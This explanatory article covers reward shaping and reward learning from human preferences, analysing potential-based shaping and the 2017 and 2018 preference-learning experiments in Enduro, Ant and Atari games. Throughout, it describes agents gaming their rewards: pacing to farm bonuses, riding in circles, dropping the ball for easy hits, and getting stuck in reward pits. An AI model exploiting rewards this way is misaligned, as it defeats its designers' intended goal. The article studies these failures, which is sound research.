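# Human feedback as reward shaping and as specification of the objective

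## How a reward can state a goal or guide a learner

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward that rates the result, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward. In a video game, the reward can be the score. Tasks such as scrambling an egg or giving a helpful answer have no built-in score, so researchers often ask people to judge what the program does and use those judgements as all or part of the reward.

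Feedback of this kind can define a program's task, or it can guide the program towards a goal that something else has already set. A swimming teacher gives guidance when she praises a better kick long before the pupil can cross the pool. Evaluators seldom separate the two uses, and you can't tell from a number which one they meant. If a program treats guidance as the goal, it may perfect its kick to earn the teacher's praise and never cross the pool.

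### Agents, returns and values

The agent is the program that acts. At each step it is in some state, which includes everything about the situation that affects what happens next, and it chooses an action. The environment then puts the agent in a new state and gives it a reward. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it may involve chance. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines the other terms compactly, and a simple example of a corridor illustrates them.

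In a simple example, an agent starts in a corridor, four steps from a goal. The states are the squares of the corridor, and the actions are a step towards the goal and a step away from it. The agent earns a reward of 10 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode, and no reward for anything else.

The return of a path is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less. A reward received t steps after the first step is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, an agent that walks straight to the goal collects the reward of 10 on the fourth step, three steps after the first, so its return is 10 × 0.99³, or about 9.70. A slower agent gets less, and one that never arrives gets nothing. An optimal policy is one whose expected return no other policy exceeds, which here means walking straight to the goal.

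The value function gives the expected return from each state for an agent that follows a given policy. Under the optimal policy, the value is 10 on the square next to the goal, 9.90 one square further back and 9.70 at the start. The advantage of an action compares its expected return with the policy's average return from the same state. Two steps from the goal, an agent that steps away and then walks in gets a return of 9.70 instead of 9.90, so stepping away has an advantage of about −0.20. Stepping forward has an advantage of 0 because the optimal policy already does that.

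### Why rare rewards are hard to learn from

An agent taking random steps will soon reach the end of a short corridor, but it may never reach its goal in a large building. Until it first does, every policy receives zero reward, so the learning algorithm has no basis for choosing between them. Researchers call such a reward sparse. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a review of the field, gives the example of robots that register success only after a whole sequence of reaching, grasping and placing. Delay makes learning harder still, because the reward is a single number that arrives after many actions, and the algorithm has to work out which of them contributed to it.

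In the lecture slides *Shaping*, Parr (2024) describes teaching a dog to fetch slippers. A trainer who waits for the dog to complete the whole task may never get to reward it. So the trainer first rewards the dog for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up, and finally for bringing them. Psychologists call this shaping. In reinforcement learning, reward shaping means adding an extra reward F to the true reward R, which measures how well the agent did. The agent trains on R + F, but its designers evaluate it on R alone.

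### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Asking people to score every step would take far too long, since agents may need thousands of hours of practice. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, instead trained a neural network to predict the reward from a modest number of human comparisons. Their system ran three processes at the same time. An agent acted in a game or a physics simulation and learned to maximise the predicted reward, using an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The system picked pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour, and a person marked which clip was better, rated them equal, or declined to compare them. The network adjusted its predictions to fit all the comparisons so far.

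The link between comparisons and reward is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r̂₁ for the total predicted reward over clip 1 and r̂₂ for the total over clip 2. Then:

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(r̂₁) / (exp(r̂₁) + exp(r̂₂))

Equal totals give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 raises it to 73%, and a lead of 3 to 95%. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, using the difference between two players' ratings to predict how often one beats the other. Training looks for the reward that makes people's actual choices most probable. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

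The formula uses only differences in reward, so adding 5 to the reward of every step changes no predictions as long as the clips are equally long. Comparisons therefore don't determine the zero point of the learned reward, and Christiano and colleagues set it by convention, normalizing the rewards to an average of zero. This choice matters in a task that can end early, because a positive reward on every step gives the learner a reason to prolong the task.

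The contractors took three to five seconds to compare an average pair of clips, for a total of between half an hour and five hours per task. As a check, the researchers also ran versions in which a program always chose the clip with the higher true reward. These synthetic labels match the true reward's ranking of clips, so a difference between an agent trained on them and one trained on human comparisons probably comes from something in the human judgements.

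### Adding guidance or replacing the goal

In these experiments the agent never saw the true reward, so the learned reward had to define the task. But Christiano and colleagues remarked that human feedback might train the agent better than the true reward would, by providing "a better-shaped reward".

Defining a goal and guiding a learner are separate merits. A reward defines a goal correctly if the behaviour that earns the most reward is the behaviour its designers want, however long the agent takes to find it. It guides well if an agent that still performs badly can tell from it, early and often, which changes are improvements. The reward of 10 at the end of the corridor defines the goal perfectly but guides the agent poorly if the corridor is long. Rewarding every step in the right direction guides the agent from its first move, but it may define a different task.

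When designers add guidance to a true reward, the true reward stays in the sum as a point of reference. A reward fitted to comparisons usually replaces the true reward, a distinction Bahrpeyma stresses, and the agent then receives goal and guidance as a single number that does not distinguish them. Scores for each step of a language model's reasoning can also serve as either goal or guidance. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream in front of an AI assistant. The assistant should cook vegetables more often if she enjoys them, but look for healthier ice cream if she dislikes vegetables and eats them for her health.

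### A bonus that makes pacing pay

The corridor shows how guidance can take over. Add a bonus of 1 for every step towards the goal, and charge nothing for a step back. The direct walk now earns 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ ≈ 3.94 in bonuses on top of its 9.70, or about 14 in all. An agent that steps forward, steps back and repeats this for ever collects 1 on every second step:

1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50

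So the best policy never reaches the goal. Even on the last square before it, stepping into the goal is worth 11, while turning back to pace is worth almost 50. The reward for reaching the goal would have to be about 49 before finishing became the better choice.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, ran into this problem when they trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function," they wrote (quoted in Klassen's 2016 slide presentation, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). Parr gives a similar example from robot soccer, in which designers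 add a reward for getting the ball. The robot may then vibrate against the ball, touching it repeatedly, and never try to score.

### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, took up the bicycle and worked out which bonuses are safe. Their answer uses a potential, a function Φ that attaches a number to each state, higher for more promising states. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is the discounted change in potential:

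F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Adding such a bonus doesn't change the optimal policies, whatever the values of Φ. No other additive bonus has this property in every environment.

The first half of the theorem holds because the terms cancel along a path. Take a path through s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃ and write out its discounted bonuses:

- first step: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- second step: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- third step: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

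Each step adds the discounted potential of the state it reaches, and the next step subtracts the same amount, so the total over three steps is γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). If the path stops in a terminal state (one that ends the episode) with a potential of zero, or runs so long that discounting shrinks the first term to nothing, what remains is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, and their order stays the same. As Klassen points out, this protects near-optimal policies as well as optimal ones. Terminal states need a potential of zero because any potential left over at the end would reward the agent for stopping in one place rather than another.

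In the same corridor, setting Φ to minus the distance to the goal makes it −4 at the start and 0 at the goal. The four steps of the direct walk earn bonuses of 1.03, 1.02, 1.01 and 1.00, which add up to exactly 4 after discounting. A step back from the second square to the first earns 0.99 × (−4) + 3 = −0.96. One lap of pacing between these squares therefore earns only 1.03 − 0.99 × 0.96 ≈ 0.08, and endless laps add up to 4 after discounting. The direct walk earns the same 4 in addition to its 9.70.

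| Behaviour from the start | True reward only | Bonus of 1 per step forward | Potential: minus the distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walk straight to the goal | 9.70 | 13.64 | 13.70 |
| Step forward, step back, then walk in | 9.51 | 14.37 | 13.51 |
| Pace for ever | 0 | 50.25 | 4.00 |

Subtracting 4 from each entry in the last column gives the first column of numbers. With the crude bonus, by contrast, one detour is enough to earn more than the direct walk. A lap under the potential does earn a little reward. As Bahrpeyma notes in correcting a common misstatement, cycles can earn shaping reward, but no policy can raise its total by going round them.

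*Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection, restates the second half of the theorem in full: for any bonus of another form, some environment exists in which no policy that is optimal with the bonus is optimal without it. A crude bonus still does no harm in plenty of environments, including the corridor with a goal worth 60. But without knowing the environment, no one can guarantee that it will be harmless.

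### Potential as a starting estimate

A bonus that cannot change the goal can still change how the agent learns. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) showed that adding such a bonus is equivalent to starting the agent with different value estimates. The proof concerns Q-learning, which keeps a table with an estimated return for every action in every state. After each step, Q-learning moves the entry for the action just taken towards the reward received plus the discounted best estimate for the next state.

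Wiewiora compared two such learners. The first receives potential-based bonuses and starts with an ordinary table, such as all zeros. The second receives no bonuses, but starts with the same table with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. Given the same experiences, both tables change by the same amounts at every update. The bonus adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first learner's correction. In the second learner's correction, the estimate for the next state contributes γΦ(s′) and the entry being revised contributes −Φ(s). The tables therefore always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. So the two learners choose actions with identical probabilities, provided their rule for choosing depends only on differences between the estimates, as almost all common rules do.

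Potential-based shaping is an initial estimate of how good each state is, which experience then corrects. Wiewiora cites earlier work showing that when an agent must reach a goal and its initial estimates are too low, it can need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal even once. In deterministic environments, initial estimates that are too high reduce this to polynomial time. The proof applies to estimates stored in tables, and Bahrpeyma warns against extending it to neural networks without qualification.

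The ideal guess is the optimal value function. With it as the potential in the corridor, every step forward earns a shaped reward of exactly 0, while stepping back from the square two steps from the goal earns about −0.20. These are the optimal advantages given earlier, so an agent can now act perfectly by maximizing only its next reward.

Most guesses are worse than that. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) measured how much this matters in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*. Their agents crossed small grid worlds, saw only the few squares around them, and received true reward only on reaching the goal. Some agents also got the crude bonus, which rewarded progress in straight-line distance with no penalty for retreat. None of 20 such runs learned the task. The trained agents moved in loops in nearly every episode, and they collected 11.0 to 11.5 in bonuses in an episode that ran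 out of time, compared with 2.05 to 2.50 when the same distances were used as a potential.

Even in the correct form, a potential based on straight-line distance did not help agents learn faster in a world with a strip of lava and a single gap. A potential based on the shortest safe path raised the success rate averaged over training from 0.56 to 0.84, and from 0.44 to 0.79 for agents with a narrower view. But in a world with a wall in place of the lava, 3 of 10 narrow-view runs with the shortest-path potential never learned, although every run without shaping did. Khabibullaev and Dandekar could not establish why.

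The straight-line potential also led agents into the lava. With the wider view, about 53% of early training episodes ended there, compared with about 23% without shaping. Lava ends the episode, so its potential has to be zero, and an agent that steps into it from a square with negative potential gets a bonus equal to the size of that potential. Halfway to the goal, that bonus is about 0.5, while the best step forward gives about 0.12. Over a complete episode, the bonuses add up to the same total whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so dying is never the best policy, but an agent early in training has not learned this yet.

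### When judgements already contain the guess

A person who compares a clip of a robot halfway to its feet with one of a robot flat on its back prefers the first because it looks closer to walking. The person is estimating value, or what will probably follow, not computing a difference in potentials. The method of Christiano and colleagues records that estimate as reward.

Marklund and colleagues analyzed a simple model in which people judge a clip by the reward it contains plus the value of the state in which it ends. The Bradley-Terry fit treats the choice as depending only on the reward in the clip. Given unlimited comparisons between single steps that together connect all the states, the fitted reward equals the optimal value function up to a constant. With longer clips, it is a mixture of reward and value.

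The optimal value function was the best guide an agent could have when used as a potential, but it fails badly as a plain reward, given for being in a state rather than for the change between states. An agent in the corridor could collect nearly 1,000 by pacing beside the goal and receiving about 10 a step.

Even a small amount of credit for progress in the learned reward can lead to a very bad policy. Marklund and colleagues built an example in which the agent spends most of its time in an ordinary state with a reward of zero. From there it can move to a stepping stone, where the reward is −1 per step, and then to a goal, which gives a large reward M and sends the agent back to the ordinary state. The best policy goes straight on from the stepping stone to the goal. If the learned reward credits the stepping stone with a twentieth of M, an agent that maximises it stays there forever, and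 its true average reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible in this environment. The example depends on a goal that the agent can reach only occasionally and a halfway point where it can stay indefinitely. Many tasks lack these features, and in those, crediting progress may be harmless or helpful.

Evaluating an experiment that trains an agent on human feedback requires more than the final score. Readers also need to know whether the evaluators rewarded the result, progress towards it, or their own way of getting there, and whether that changed which policy was best. An agent that loiters, with a high learned reward and a poor true score, suggests that it did. The baseline matters too. An agent trained on human judgements may beat one trained on a sparse true reward only because agents learn slowly from sparse rewards, in which case a well-chosen potential-based shaping reward might have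 helped as much.

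## Enduro and the Ant robot, where human feedback beat the true reward

Christiano and colleagues hoped only that agents trained on labels would do nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. On most of their fifteen tasks, human labels worked about as well as synthetic ones or somewhat worse, but three results were better than that. In the racing game Enduro, an agent trained on human labels beat one trained on the game's score. On a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, human labels beat synthetic ones. On the robot tasks generally, 1,400 synthetic labels, which involved no person, produced slightly better agents than the true reward did. All three results look like reward shaping, but the shaping had a different source in each.

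### Fifteen tasks and one human run of each

Eight of the tasks used robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, and seven were Atari games. People answered 700 queries for each robot task and 5,500 for each game. Most labellers were contractors who knew neither the tasks nor the algorithm, but one of the researchers labelled two robot tasks. Each clip lasted 1.5 seconds for the robots and 1.7 seconds for the games.

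The researchers tried to make the labels the agent's only source of information about the goal. They blacked out the score on the Atari screen, and in Enduro the speedometer too. They also hid the ends of episodes from the agent, because a simulation that stops whenever the robot falls over reveals that falling is bad. On the robot tasks, they replaced these endings with a penalty in the true reward. They also dropped the usual penalty for large torques, because people can't see torques in a video. The "true reward" for the robots was therefore the benchmark's reward, modified to fit what a person could judge.

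With 700 labels on a robot task, human feedback was usually at least half as efficient as synthetic feedback and at best equally efficient. On the games, it often did about as well as synthetic feedback that used 40% fewer labels. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level. The synthetic and true-reward results are averages of five runs on the robot tasks and three on the games, but each of the fifteen human results is a single run, so one or two could have come out ahead by luck.

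### What the researchers told the labellers

Contractors who labelled Atari clips first had to play the game for five minutes. They then had to pick the clip "in which better things happen". The instructions for the robot tasks also told them to judge only "events you actually witness in the clip". They were to ignore how the agent had got into its situation and how many lives it had left. The one-line guide to good play in Enduro was "pass as many cars as you can, and don't get passed by cars".

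Read literally, this instruction asks labellers to judge the reward inside the clip without guessing what happens next. It should suppress the habit that Marklund and colleagues model, in which people add the value of the final state to the reward they saw. But the distinction is hard to apply, because a car closing on the one ahead is an event in the clip, and a labeller can count it as a better thing without predicting anything. In *Learning through human feedback*, a post for the general public, three of the researchers (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) even described the question as which clip best shows steps towards the goal.

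### Enduro: credit for gaining on the next car

In Enduro, the player steers a racing car and has to overtake 200 cars on the first day and 300 on each later day (Farama Foundation, *Enduro*). An agent that steers and accelerates at random almost never overtakes anyone, which Christiano and colleagues give as the reason their reinforcement learning algorithm, A3C, had trouble learning the game from its score. Synthetic labels, which a program produces by comparing the scores of two clips, didn't help because two clips without any points are always tied.

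A person watching the same two clips can see that one car is gaining on the traffic and the other is moving slowly along the verge. Christiano and colleagues report that the labellers tended to reward any progress towards passing cars, "essentially shaping the reward". The agent trained on the labellers' feedback outperformed A3C trained on the score, and performed comparably to DQN, an older algorithm.

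The crude bonus in the corridor also rewarded progress, and an agent could collect it repeatedly by pacing back and forth. The Enduro agent did not learn the equivalent trick of creeping up on a car, dropping back and creeping up again. Christiano and colleagues don't discuss why, but the rules given to the labellers suggest an answer. Dropping back looks bad in a clip, and the rules explicitly treated being overtaken as bad, so a labeller who credits gains and marks down losses is roughly rewarding changes in position. That is close to potential-based shaping, where gaining ground and then losing it earns almost nothing overall. Gaining on a car at speed also tends to end in passing it, so the behaviour the labellers rewarded differed little from the goal.

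Labelling also continued throughout training, so people could penalise bad behaviour once it appeared. The researchers tested how much this mattered by collecting a full set of synthetic labels at the start instead. In Pong, the resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same rally endlessly. The early labels had captured only part of the true reward, and the agent maximised that part.

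Human labels also replaced the game's own goal outright in Enduro. With about 1,300 queries, the researchers trained an agent to drive level with other cars, neither passing nor falling behind, which earns a poor score in the game. The agent did so for much of each episode, although changes in the background confused it. Matthew Rahtz reproduced this behaviour with human labels in his independent reimplementation, released as *learning from human preferences*. His result supports using the method to specify a goal, but the release does not include a replication of the overtaking result.

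### Ant: a priority that the researchers wrote down

For Ant, the labellers' instructions put standing upright first. If neither robot was upright, the one with the higher centre was better. Speed to the right was only a tie-breaker for when both robots were upright or neither was. For two other walking robots, Hopper and Walker, movement to the right came first and height was the tie-breaker.

The agent trained on these labels did significantly better than agents trained on synthetic labels. Christiano and colleagues credit the upright rule, which "proved to be useful reward shaping". The true reward already contained a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful. One plausible reason is that the bonus was added to other terms, so a robot could make up for bad posture by lurching forward fast enough. Under the written rule, a fallen robot never ranks above a standing one, however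 fast it moves, so an agent early in training gets a clear signal to stay upright before speed matters.

The rule probably did not change which policy was best. If the fastest gait is upright, it ranks first under either ordering. But if a robot could travel faster by tumbling, the rule would steer it away from the highest true reward.

But the shaping on Ant came from the researchers, who wrote the priority that the contractors applied. A program that reads the robot's height and speed could have applied the same priority, and would have been the right control. The synthetic labels came from the true reward instead, so the comparison mixes the effect of human judgement with the effect of a better rule. The result also rests on one human run, and luck is harder to exclude than in Enduro because the agents it beat were already learning something.

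### Better shape without a human

On the robot tasks, agents trained on 700 synthetic labels nearly matched agents trained on the true reward, and with 1,400 labels they did slightly better. The labels contain nothing that isn't in the true reward, but Christiano and colleagues suggest that agents learned more from the fitted reward because the fitting procedure gives positive reward to all behaviour that is typically followed by high reward.

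A label records only which clip had the higher total reward, not which of its steps earned that reward, and a robot clip contains between 15 and 60 steps. A network trained on such labels may therefore assign reward to whatever usually occurs alongside high reward, including the movements that lead up to it. Rahtz thought he saw something similar in Pong while watching a graph of the rewards predicted by a network trained on synthetic labels. The network seemed to predict a small positive reward each time the agent hit the ball, although hitting the ball scores nothing in Pong.

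Christiano and colleagues qualify their explanation with a "perhaps", and the training set-up suggests another possible one. When agents learned from a fitted reward, the researchers added a bonus for keeping the policy random, because a changing reward calls for more exploration. This entropy bonus was the only setting of the robots' learning algorithm that they adjusted. The extra exploration alone may put an agent slightly ahead. It doesn't confound the Ant comparison, because the human and synthetic runs both learned from fitted rewards. Later work on preferences that track regret gave a formal account of why a learned reward can be easier to learn from.

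### A learner that explored badly

OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), said that feedback sometimes beats the normal reward because the human "shapes the reward better than whoever wrote the environment's reward". Enduro is the most striking case, so this general claim depends a good deal on why A3C failed there.

A3C is an actor-critic method. The actor is a policy that the algorithm adjusts directly, and the critic estimates values, which the algorithm uses to calculate the advantage of each action. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) introduced A3C, in which many copies of the agent learn in parallel. Christiano and colleagues used a version called A2C, in which the copies update together. DQN instead extends Q-learning to neural networks and stores its experiences so that it can learn from each one many times.

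Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, kept the reward-learning method but replaced A3C with an improved version of DQN. With 6,800 synthetic labels and no human guidance, DQN scored about 1,600 in Enduro, and with half as many labels it scored 1,400. They list A3C's score as 0 with either 3,300 or 5,500 synthetic labels. But A3C did better in Beamrider, a shooting game, where it reached 10,000 against 3,000 to 4,000 for DQN.

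Benchmarks that train on the true reward show the same pattern. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, an actor-critic method that limits how far each update can move the policy. *SLM Lab* (Keng, Graesser and Cvitkovic, 2019) ran several algorithms in a single code base so that differences in score would reflect the algorithms. Both papers trained agents for 40 million frames.

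| Learner | Trained on | Enduro score | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random actions | nothing | 0 | Keng and colleagues |
| A2C | true reward | 0 | Schulman and colleagues |
| A2C, fixed look-ahead | true reward | 0 | Keng and colleagues |
| A2C, blended look-aheads | true reward | 787 | Keng and colleagues |
| PPO | true reward | 758 | Schulman and colleagues |
| PPO | true reward | 1,926 | Keng and colleagues |
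| DQN | true reward | 437 | Keng and colleagues |
| A3C | 5,500 synthetic labels | 0 | Ibarz and colleagues |
| Improved DQN | 6,800 synthetic labels | about 1,600 | Ibarz and colleagues |

The two A2C rows from Keng and colleagues are the most informative, because the two versions differ only in how they estimate advantages. One uses a fixed look-ahead, adding up the rewards of the next few steps and relying on the critic for everything after that. The other blends look-aheads of many lengths. Christiano and colleagues used a fixed look-ahead of five steps, about a third of a second of play. So an agent can learn from Enduro's score, but the score was too sparse for their learner with the settings they used.

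The exact reason is less clear. DQN's reuse of old experience may not explain it, because Schulman and colleagues also tested ACER, an actor-critic method that replays its experience, and it scored 0. Training time also matters. In *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), PPO had reached only 13 points after 10 million frames, when DQN already had 589.

If human labels had helped mainly by making up for poor exploration, their advantage should disappear with a learner that explores well enough, and it seems to have. Ibarz and colleagues also trained DQN-based agents on human labels, and Beamrider was the only game in which human labels beat synthetic ones. In several other games, human guidance hurt performance. The test isn't clean, because these agents also started from recordings of human play, which held them back in Enduro. In another comparison, an agent trained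 on the true reward scored 1,930 in Enduro, while one trained on synthetic labels scored 1,200. This comparison favours the true reward because, as Ibarz and colleagues point out, the labels covered less than 1% of the agent's experience.

Leike and colleagues called the original human-labelled result superhuman, but human performance in Enduro is easy to beat. Ibarz and colleagues recorded an expert player who averaged 641 points, and their trained agents scored higher in every condition.

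In the 2017 experiment, human labels helped a learner make progress when neither the score nor synthetic labels could. Its jump from nothing to the level of DQN is hard to attribute to luck, even in one run. This is good evidence that people can guide a stuck learner, but much weaker evidence that they shape rewards better than designers do, because the comparison was with a bare score that nobody had shaped. A fairer comparison would have been A3C trained on the score plus a potential-based bonus for closing the gap to the next car.

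### Adding a human reward to change the aim

In Enduro and on Ant, the true reward had the last word. Human labels could help an agent earn more of it, but they could not show that it was the wrong thing to earn. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, gave human judgement a different job. Their simulated vehicle drives off-road to a goal and must avoid obstacles. At every step it receives

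total reward = task reward + λ × learned human reward

where λ sets how much the human part counts. The task reward was already shaped, with payments for progress and penalties for driving close to obstacles. The human part came from 350 comparisons between drives with the same start, goal and obstacles. Labellers also ticked reasons for their choice, such as safe clearance, a shorter path or smoothness, and the network learned to predict the reasons along with the choices.

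This human reward is not a difference in potentials, so it can change which policy is best. Nayak and colleagues intended this, because they wanted the task reward to specify what the vehicle should accomplish and the human reward to specify how. A vehicle that takes a wider, slower line round a rock may earn less task reward and still be the better driver according to the people who labelled it. So "beating the task reward" can't mean collecting more of it here, although it did in Enduro.

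With λ at 0.2, the vehicle reached its goal without a collision in 77.5% of test drives, compared with 67.5% with the task reward alone. The average path length hardly changed (10.92 compared with 11.02). The feedback could have raised the success rate by guiding learning as much as by changing the aim, because the task reward already gave credit for reaching the goal and penalized collisions. Clearance and human opinion are better evidence of whether the aim changed. Nayak and colleagues therefore had three annotators choose between matched drives without knowing which policy had produced them.

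When the reward network learned only from the annotators' choices, they preferred the resulting drives just 23.1% of the time at λ = 0.2. Training it on their reasons as well raised this to 66.6%. Penalising large or jumpy rewards, without using the reasons, raised it to 81.8% and gave the highest success rate, 81.7%. Combining the reasons with the penalties gave the widest clearance from obstacles but a success rate of 73.3%. These figures come from a small set of simulated scenes, and with no true reward to compare against, the best version depends on whether one prioritises success rate, clearance or annotator preference.

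In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025), a human annotator and a hand-written shaped reward picked the same clip of drone flight in only 60.7% of comparisons, excluding ties. Here too, the researchers attributed the disagreement to the reward rather than to a careless annotator. They concluded that the reward missed much of what an observer values in an acrobatic manoeuvre. A policy trained on 1,000 of the human labels flew the manoeuvre, a powerloop, in simulation and on a real drone.

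## The 2018 Atari experiments, where human guidance misled the agent

In 2017, human labellers helped a stuck agent start learning Enduro by giving it credit for progress. A year later, Ibarz and colleagues found that human labels beat synthetic ones only in Beamrider. Human labels did clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and about as well in most of the other games. The 2018 experiments added three games in which an agent must explore for a long time before it scores, and a person who can see the way forward might have been expected to help most in these.

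### Nine games, with recordings of an expert

The three new games were Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The other six (Beamrider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q*bert and Seaquest) came from the 2017 experiments. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents trained on labels alone made no progress, so the main experiments also used demonstrations, which were recordings of an expert game tester playing three to nine episodes of each game.

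The learner was DQfD, a version of DQN introduced in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017). Before playing, it trains on the recordings until it assigns the expert's action a higher value than every other action, by a fixed margin. It also keeps the recordings in its memory throughout training, so they continue to influence it towards the expert's play.

Labelling worked much as it had in 2017. The labeller compared 500 pairs of 1.7-second clips at the start and another 6,300 during 50 million steps of play. At 750 labels an hour, a person needs about nine hours for all 6,800. The human labellers were contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning. Each human result comes from a single run, while the synthetic results average three. In some synthetic experiments, a program also added 1,000 automatic labels by pairing each clip of the agent's early play with a clip of the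 expert's and marking the expert's as better.

A low score in this set-up can have four causes. The reward network may not fit the labels, the agent may not maximise the learned reward, the labellers may make mistakes, or they may want something other than a high score. Only the first two can apply when the labels are synthetic. To look for the other two, Ibarz and colleagues plotted learned reward against game score over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. In Q*bert, where the player changes the colour of tiles by hopping on them, the reward learned from human labels did not distinguish changing one tile from changing two over short stretches. It followed the score well over long stretches, so this did little harm. In Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, the reward learned from human labels did not match the score.

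### Credit for hitting the ball

In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth, and one scores when the other misses. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. The labellers in both games cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. Ibarz and colleagues write that, as a result, it was sometimes "worth dropping the ball to score an easy hit on restart".

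This is the same problem as in the corridor with a bonus of 1 for each step forward and no penalty for a step back. Hitting the ball corresponds to a step forward, and losing it corresponds to a step back that sets up another easy hit. The agent stops gaining from this cycle only if the learned reward's penalty for a lost ball is larger than its reward for the next easy hit.

The instructions may be partly to blame. The contractors in 2018 judged only what a clip showed, following the rule that Christiano and colleagues had used. For Breakout, the 2017 guide to good play listed hitting the ball with the paddle first and then breaking blocks. For Pong, it listed only getting the ball past the opponent and keeping it from getting past one's own paddle. If the 2018 contractors used the same guide, their preference for hits in Pong was their own. Such a preference is easy to form because a 1.7-second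 clip can show a good return and end before the point is scored.

Credit for hits is harmless if it is small relative to the reward for a point. Rahtz's reward network seemed to give some too, and the synthetic-label agents of Ibarz and colleagues scored 19 out of a possible 21 in Pong. The agent trained on human labels also played Pong significantly better with 6,800 labels than with 3,400, so the labellers' habit did not stop it from improving.

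### A penalty for dying

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a temple full of traps, collecting keys and opening doors. Dying does not lower the score, but the labellers punished it, and the agent became passive.

The human labellers' judgement that deaths are bad was reasonable. The 2017 instructions described any clip that shows a death as "definitely bad", and a player who dies does lose one of a few lives. But an agent that maximises the score already has a reason to protect its lives, because it needs them to earn more points. A separate penalty counts the same loss twice. The synthetic labeller also applied a penalty, but only when the whole game ended.

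Such a penalty can make doing nothing the best policy. Suppose a trapdoor in the corridor opens at random on half of all attempts and drops the agent back at the start. An agent that keeps trying will fall once on average before it reaches the goal. Ignoring discounting, its expected total reward is 10 with no penalty for falling, 7 with a penalty of 3, and −2 with a penalty of 12. In the last case, it does better to stand still and collect 0. A smaller penalty is enough to have this effect on a more dangerous route. If the trapdoor opens nine times out of ten, the agent falls nine times on average, so any penalty above about 1.1 keeps it at the start.

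A potential-based version would not have this effect. The agent would lose potential when it fell and regain it by walking back up the corridor, so falling would only delay it.

Similar guidance may have helped in Beamrider, where the 2017 guide called getting shot "very bad". Enemies keep coming, so an agent that concentrates on staying alive still has targets, whereas an agent that stands still in Montezuma's Revenge scores nothing. This is only a guess. Ibarz and colleagues say the human advantage in Beamrider was probably due to implicit reward shaping, but they don't say which behaviour the labellers favoured, and one run could also have been lucky.

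*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for training agents on learned rewards, allows for this kind of guidance. If an agent learns imperfectly, its reward may need to steer it away from unsafe states as well as capture what people want. The trapdoor suggests that the hard part is getting the size of the penalty right, and labellers who only choose between clips can't control that directly.

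### Reward pits

Ibarz and colleagues also examined the labels and found that the human annotator preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. These preferences created what they call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive behaviour that achieved nothing, instead of drawing it onwards. They don't say which games had reward pits or describe any of them in detail.

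If the agent receives the value of each state as a plain reward, the corridor has a pit of this kind beside the goal. A labeller who prefers the clip of an agent heading for an unopened door wants the agent to go through it. But under the fitted reward, the agent gets credit for being near the door, and it can keep collecting that credit for as long as it stays there.

The design of the reward network probably made this worse. The network calculates each reward from four consecutive images, covering about a quarter of a second, and has no record of where the agent has been. Exploring a passage is useful the first time, but the hundredth visit can look the same and so earn the same reward. If a labeller marks down the hundredth visit, the reward for the first falls too.

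Ibarz and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research on how people give feedback had argued that people are bad at shaping rewards. Demonstrations guided exploration more consistently. In Q*bert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 synthetic labels outperformed one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. An expert demonstration shows the whole route, including what to do after going through the door.

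### Separating guidance from mistakes

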